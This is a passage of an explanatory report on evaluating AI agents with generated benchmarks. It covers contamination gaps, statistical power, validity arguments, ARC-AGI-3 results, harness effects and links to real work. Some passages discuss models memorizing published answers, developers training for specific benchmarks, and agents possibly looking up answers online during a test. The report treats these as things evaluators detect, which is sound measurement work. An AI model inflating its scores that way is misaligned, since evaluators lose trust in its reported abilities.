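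In a trial of PARAMETR-Bench, Claude and Gemini both scored lowest on the "hard" setting, as intended, but higher on "medium" than on "easy". This may be chance, since the trial used only two seeds. The settings may also reflect what people find hard rather than what models find hard. Or the scoring may be responsible, because easier instances contain less data and each mistake therefore removes a larger share of the points. Scores on public and private seeds can still be compared if both sets use the same difficulty setting, but not if one is "easy" and the other "medium".

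The private seeds also have to be hard to guess. PARAMETR-Bench has a public generator and uses 10, 11, 12 and 13 as its public seeds. If the private seeds were 14 to 17, anyone who generated instances from the first hundred seeds for practice would have the private instances too. Large random seeds avoid this problem. Testing a model on a company's servers sends the private instances to that company, so evaluators need either a promise that it won't train on them or new private seeds for every round.

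### How many instances reveal a gap

A gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors wide for evaluators to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. For a pass-or-fail test with one template and one run per instance, this gives the number of instances needed in each set:

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the agent's pass rate on public instances, and p₂ is its pass rate on private ones. The table uses an assumed p₂ of 60%.

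| Pass rate on public instances | Gap | Instances needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5 points | About 1,470 |
| 70% | 10 points | About 350 |
| 80% | 20 points | About 80 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many instances. Pass rates close to 100% vary less, so detecting a rise from 90% to 95% takes only about 430 instances per set.

PARAMETR-Bench gives partial credit, which makes each instance more informative than a pass or fail. Suppose an agent's scores on different instances of the same task have a standard deviation of 25 points. Detecting a 5-point gap would then take about 390 instances per set. With 16 per set, the standard error of the gap is 8.8 points (25 × √(2/16)), so the experiment would probably detect only a gap of about 25 points or more. It could detect a model that had memorized most of the answers, but probably not one that had memorized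 a few.

Each run of 16 instances produces about 1,900 grading decisions, but they are not independent, because an agent that misreads an image at the start of a task also gets many of the later steps wrong. The decisions therefore carry far less information than 1,900 independent ones, which would be enough to detect even a gap of 4 or 5 points. The evaluators should calculate the standard error from the scores of whole instances.

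In a test like GSM-Symbolic, the number of original questions limits how small a gap the test can detect between the score on the originals and the score on their variants. Generating more variants makes the average on the variants more precise, but the score on 100 original questions still has a standard deviation of about 3 points. A true gap of 5 points would then be statistically significant only about 40% of the time. Raising this to 80% would require templates for about 280 original questions, and GSM8K's test set has 1,319.

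This helps explain the results of the rerun. If all 20 models had truly lost 5 points, a test of this size would, on average, find a significant decline in about eight of them, which is the number Długosz and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, since the models all answered the same questions and so their results are not independent. Still, finding a significant decline in only eight models is no reason to think the other 12 were unaffected.

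### Interpreting a gap, or the absence of one

After ruling out chance, evaluators still need evidence that the agent remembers the published answers. As with the generalization gap, the best control is an agent that has seen neither set, which here means one of similar ability whose training ended before publication. Almost no such agents exist for GSM8K, because its questions came out in 2021 and the models that can solve most of them are newer.

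An agent's mistakes can reveal more than its score about whether it memorized the answers. If it reports the published tree's total of 18,342.50 for a fresh tree whose correct total is 21,067.00, it has almost certainly seen the old answer. The same is true if it gives the right total for a published tree without opening any invoices. Evaluators can detect the first case by searching the answers to fresh trees for old totals, and the second by checking the logs for which files the agent read before it answered. If the agent has web access, they also have to check that it didn't look up the total during the test.

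Even when the gap is well established, the model may not have recalled whole answers. If it trained on the published trees, it may have picked up habits that suit them, such as looking first in the folder that happened to contain most of the unpaid invoices. A search for copied totals would not detect these habits, but they still inflate the score, and the remedy is the same.

The absence of a gap is harder to interpret, because contamination can leave the two scores equal in several ways:

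- The agent learned the method from the published trees, which helps it just as much on fresh ones.
- A developer trained it on thousands of other instances from the public generator.
- The private instances leaked too.
- The agent can solve nearly all the tasks anyway, so memorized answers have little to add.
- The fresh instances are easier, and this cancels out the benefit of memorization.

GPT-4o scored the same on the original GSM8K questions and the variants, which fits several of these explanations. It may never have seen the original questions, or it may have seen all of them and gained nothing because it could already solve 95%. Still, the equal scores make it unlikely that memorization raised its score by more than about 4 points, given a standard deviation of 1.9 points for a single set and assuming the variants are no easier than the originals.

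Suppose the invoice agent passes 60% of 1,500 public trees and 60% of 1,500 private ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −3.5 to 3.5 points, so memorized totals probably added no more than 3.5 points to the public score. Evaluators should report this limit instead of claiming that the model used no memorized answers.

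## Deciding what a score says about general ability

An agent that has never practiced on the invoice generator passes 180 of 200 newly generated folder trees, or 90%, and the evaluators have found no leaks or grading errors. They could claim that the agent can total the unpaid invoices in folders like these, that it can find and combine records in general, or that it could do a bookkeeper's job. These claims need very different amounts of evidence beyond the score.

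Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, recommends treating a claim based on a test score as the conclusion of an argument. Testers write down every inference that leads from the test-taker's answers to the claim, then look for evidence for each, focusing on the most doubtful ones. Under this approach, no test is simply valid or invalid, because the same score can support one claim but not another.

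| Inference | What it assumes in the invoice test | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| From these 200 trees to all the trees the generator can produce | The 200 trees are a random sample | Randomly drawn seeds and a standard error |
| From the generator's trees to the construct | Passing takes searching for records and applying a written rule, and little else | The agent's logs, controlled changes to the trees, held-out formats and rules |
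| From the construct to work outside the test | Agents that do well on the trees also do well on real accounts | Results on real accounts, for many agents |

Because the seeds are random, the agent's 90% score on 200 environments can be used to estimate its long-run pass rate on this generator. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 points, so the long-run rate is probably between 86% and 94%.

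A distinction that the psychologist Susan Embretson drew in 1983 helps with the other two. Construct representation concerns how test-takers solve the tasks, including the steps they take and the knowledge they use. A log in which the agent reads the payment policy before it classifies any invoice is evidence about this. Nomothetic span concerns what the scores correlate with, so a correlation between pass rates and accuracy on a real company's accounts is evidence about it.

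To judge general ability from a score, evaluators need evidence that scores correlate with performance on real work and that agents solve the generated tasks as the designers intended. Scores can correlate well with real work even if agents pass by a shortcut, because newer models tend to do better at almost everything. An agent can also solve the tasks as intended without being much use in an office.

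### What random structure rewards

Random structure should favor general methods, because a script written for one tree fails on trees with a different structure. If the generator makes ten independent yes-or-no choices about structure, it can produce 1,024 kinds of tree, and an agent that can handle only half of them will not score 90%. A high score therefore rules out many narrow methods, including some that the evaluators never thought of. But it doesn't show how the agent would perform if features that stay constant in the test, such as the position of the coin in CoinRun, were changed.

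But covering a wide range of tasks doesn't require a single general ability. Berseth (2026), in *Agentick*, presents 37 kinds of generated grid puzzle, such as mazes, locked doors with colored keys, and sheep to herd into a pen. Each has four difficulty levels and a new layout for every seed. The score is 0 for random play and 1 for a reference program written for that puzzle:

Score = (agent's reward − random player's reward) / (reference program's reward − random player's reward)

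A general-purpose model and a collection of specialists can get similar scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini averaged 0.309 with no practice on the puzzles. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, averaged 0.287 using 148 separate networks, each trained on one puzzle at one difficulty level. The 37 reference programs score 1 by definition, but each can solve only its own puzzle.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, had the highest overall score (0.447) after training on 250,000 of the reference programs' moves, but led only in navigation, planning, reasoning and memory. GPT-5 mini led in generalization, and PPO led in puzzles with several agents. These differences are a reason to report scores by category. However, the generalization category has only three puzzles, so GPT-5 mini's lead there (0.437 against 0.350) might not hold for three others. Berseth also notes that the six categories are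 not a validated classification of abilities.

The memory results show why category names need checking. The trained Qwen model scored highest on the four memory puzzles (0.413), although it receives only the current state of the board and keeps no record of earlier ones. It must have scored those points without using memory. In Embretson's terms, the category's construct representation is doubtful, and testing on more seeds would not have revealed the problem.

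### What a generator leaves out

A generator can vary only what its author can describe in code. For the invoice test, that includes the number of files, their formats and a list of payment rules. A client who disputes a charge on the phone, or a manager whose request could mean two things, is much harder to generate. The test also needs an answer key, which excludes tasks on which competent bookkeepers would disagree. Berseth acknowledges similar limits in Agentick, whose puzzles are all flat, turn-based grids and leave out long tasks with tools in messy surroundings.

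A generator may also produce a different mix of easy and hard tasks from the one in real offices. Sun and colleagues proved a limit on how much this can distort a comparison between two models:

Error in the measured lead ≤ L × W

W is the average distance the test's tasks would have to move along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 to match the intended mix. L is the fastest rate at which one model's lead over the other changes with difficulty. If W is 0.1 and the lead changes by at most 5 points for every 0.1 of difficulty (L = 0.5), the measured lead is wrong by at most 5 points, so a model with a true lead of more than 5 points would still come out ahead. This limit covers only differences in difficulty, so the error could be larger if real invoices involve something the generated ones lack.

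### Chollet's case against a fixed program

A more basic objection is that skill at a known kind of task isn't intelligence at all, however many instances there are. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at unfamiliar tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes:

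Skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is high when the test situations differ a lot from anything the system or its developers could prepare for. If two agents start with the same knowledge and both pass 90% of invoice trees, the one that practiced on five trees is more intelligent by this measure than the one that practiced on 10,000. In practice, nobody can fully measure a large language model's prior knowledge, so Chollet recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge.

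Chollet classes tests such as CoinRun as measures of "local generalization", the ability to handle new examples of a familiar task. Given unlimited practice levels, even a very simple program could do well at any video game. It could store an action for every situation it meets and, in a new situation, repeat the action from the most similar old one. But it would be no better at learning a different game.

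Agentick's training results fit this argument. Before training, the Qwen model scored 0.023 when it had to choose moves without reasoning first. Training on 120,000 of the reference programs' moves raised this to 0.354, and training on 250,000 raised it to 0.447, well above GPT-5 mini. The trained model is better at Agentick, but that doesn't show it is more generally capable than GPT-5 mini. Even after training, it scored less than half as much as the reference programs.

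Chollet also objects to drawing all the tasks in a test from one fixed "master" program. Such a program limits how varied and complex the tasks can be, and a developer who works out how it operates can solve them all. The second objection is strongest when the task is to discover a hidden rule, because the generator's code lists the possible rules. Someone who has read the invoice generator's code still doesn't know which invoices are unpaid in a new tree, but they can write one script that covers every layout. A high score then no longer shows that the agent can adapt to an unfamiliar layout.

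Chollet still sees some uses for generated tasks. The paper suggests letting the test-taker request new examples of an unfamiliar task until it reliably gets them right, and scoring it by how much feedback it needed. It also suggests that the program that writes the tasks could keep learning and draw on material from the real world, so that developers cannot work out its method once and for all.

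### Hand-designed games and ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's own test, ARC, consisted mostly of handmade puzzles. Each showed a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker had to infer the rule that turned one grid into the other. Handmade tasks can still become predictable if they share a format. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, developers can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones.

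The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two versions of ARC. As evidence, it points out that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number code for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code. That shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much this raised its score.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. A studio of game developers designed the games by hand and avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. *Schema* (2026) describes 25 public games, 55 that the organizers use to test models, and another 55 for a competition. The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people playing for the first time.

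The designers check that two games are different enough by asking whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar. Most pairs of invoice trees would fail this check, because the same script solves both. Evaluators could use the same check to judge whether their templates are different tasks or variations on one.

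In March 2026, the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, while people could solve every game. Results since then have been very different.

| Date (2026) | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | Below 1% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, software that preserves its reasoning | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra, software that preserves its reasoning | 100% |
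| December | Tufa Labs, winner of the public competition | 72.56% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September figures and also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) covers the first perfect score, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the competition result. The organizers tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games, so its score is strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar games of this kind as efficiently as people do.

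It is open to dispute whether a high score shows general ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on claims about artificial general intelligence, warns that a test built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3's games all use a 64-by-64 grid and a handful of possible actions. They are more varied than invoice trees but have very little in common with most jobs.

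### How much the agent's software matters

The two September scores belong to the same model, run with different versions of the software. The standard version let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other version also preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that these two changes tripled the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

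*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the software for the score. The software preserved the model's own reasoning and supplied no solutions to the games. The lower score measures what the model can do when it loses much of its earlier thinking between moves. That is legitimate to measure, but it is a poor guide to how people would use the model.

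The software that connects a model to a generated test also affects its score. In Agentick, asking the untrained Qwen model to reason before each move raised its score from 0.023 to 0.228. Describing the board in sentences instead of showing it as a text-character map lowered that score to 0.181. At the hard level, GPT-5 mini and two other economy models failed every attempt at five of the reasoning puzzles, which Berseth takes to suggest that prompting alone cannot produce systematic search. But the software gave these models no record of their earlier moves, so the results don't show what they could do with one.

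In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how software affects scores on seven existing agent benchmarks. They kept the tasks and the criteria for success, but replaced each benchmark's software with one shared version. Some scores rose and others fell, even within the same set of tasks.

| Tasks | Model | Published score with the original software | Score with the shared software |
|---|---|---|---|
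| Databases | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Retail customer service | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| Retail customer service | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| Telecom customer service | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.9% | 69.3% |
| Telecom customer service | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2% | 85.1% |

The order of the two models reversed on the retail tasks. GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to have gained on the database tasks mainly because the original software often couldn't interpret its commands. The study compares new runs with scores other teams published earlier, so updates to the models may explain some of the changes, but they can't easily explain gaps of more than 30 points in opposite directions.

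Zhu and colleagues also ran search tasks twice, once on the live web and once on saved copies of pages, and found that results depended substantially on which evidence the agent could reach and in what form. They caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changes on the web. Generated environments have an advantage here, because an invoice tree stays the same until somebody changes it. Evaluators still have to state which software the agent used, and a claim about the model itself should hold with more than one kind of software.

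### Evidence from real work

The most direct evidence for the last inference would be a correlation, across many agents, between scores on a generated test and performance on real tasks. Such evidence is scarce. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had yet established what ARC scores predict, and Berseth's experiments cover only Agentick's own puzzles. Scores on the generated GRE questions correlated well with earlier GRE scores, but that compares one test with another. The gains on Terminal-Bench after practice in TEV-Gym show that some skills carry over from generated environments, but they don't show that a score in one of those environments predicts performance at work.

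The research group Epoch AI has tested leading models on its own work, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% on the grading rubric. In a later round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. One of the six, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

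The contrast also appears in Slay the Spire, a card game with a new random map and new cards on offer in every run. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models now win over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, but that AI cannot yet automate Epoch's work.

Despite these results, game scores may still help predict performance at work. GPT-6 Astra did extremely well on ARC-AGI-3 and was also one of the two best models on Epoch's tasks. A test can predict which agents will do better at a job without showing whether any of them is good enough to do it. Epoch also used only 11 tasks from a single organization.

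Hong, Burnham and Bye suggest several reasons for the gap. Benchmarks tend to favor work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark. Designers often set the difficulty to distinguish new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people. Epoch's own tasks require a model to gather context and choose tools, while a generated environment supplies much of this in advance.

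Estimating the correlation reliably would take results from many more models. If six models showed a correlation of 0.8 between a generated test and real work, the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 0.98. With 30 models, it would run from 0.62 to 0.90. The models should also be of similar overall ability. If they range from very weak to very strong, almost any two tests will correlate, so a correlation would be weak evidence that the generated test measures anything specific to record-keeping.

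### What 90% on the invoice test supports

| Claim | Does the score support it? | Further test needed |
|---|---|---|
| This agent, with this software, passes about 90% of the generator's trees | Yes, to within about 4 points | None |
| It can find payment records and apply a written rule | Partly | Pairs of trees that differ only in the rule, and formats and rules it has not practiced on |
| It can do office record-keeping | No | Many templates based on a list of real record-keeping tasks, and another team's generator |
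| It can total this company's unpaid invoices | No | The company's own past invoices |
| It could do a bookkeeper's job | No | A supervised trial in an office |

Pairs of trees are an easy way to test the second claim. Both trees contain the same invoices, but one tree's policy counts part-paid invoices in full and the other's counts only the unpaid remainder. An agent that ignores the policy will report the same total for both trees. If an agent gets both totals right in most pairs, it is probably applying the policy.

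To test the claim about a particular company, the evaluators could collect 50 months of past invoices and have bookkeepers work out the correct totals. Suppose the agent gets 30 of the 50 right, or 60%. The 30-point drop from its score on the generated tests has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The failures might involve duplicate invoices or handwritten corrections, which the generator never produces. The evaluators can add those features to the generator, but they need other real invoices to check whether the new version predicts performance better.

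If the agent instead gets 45 of the 50 months right, the company has good evidence that the agent can total these invoices. But it doesn't know whether the agent would notice that a supplier forgot to send one, or what the agent would do if a client refused to pay. A bookkeeper handles both, so the company would have to give the agent that work under supervision before claiming it could do a bookkeeper's job.
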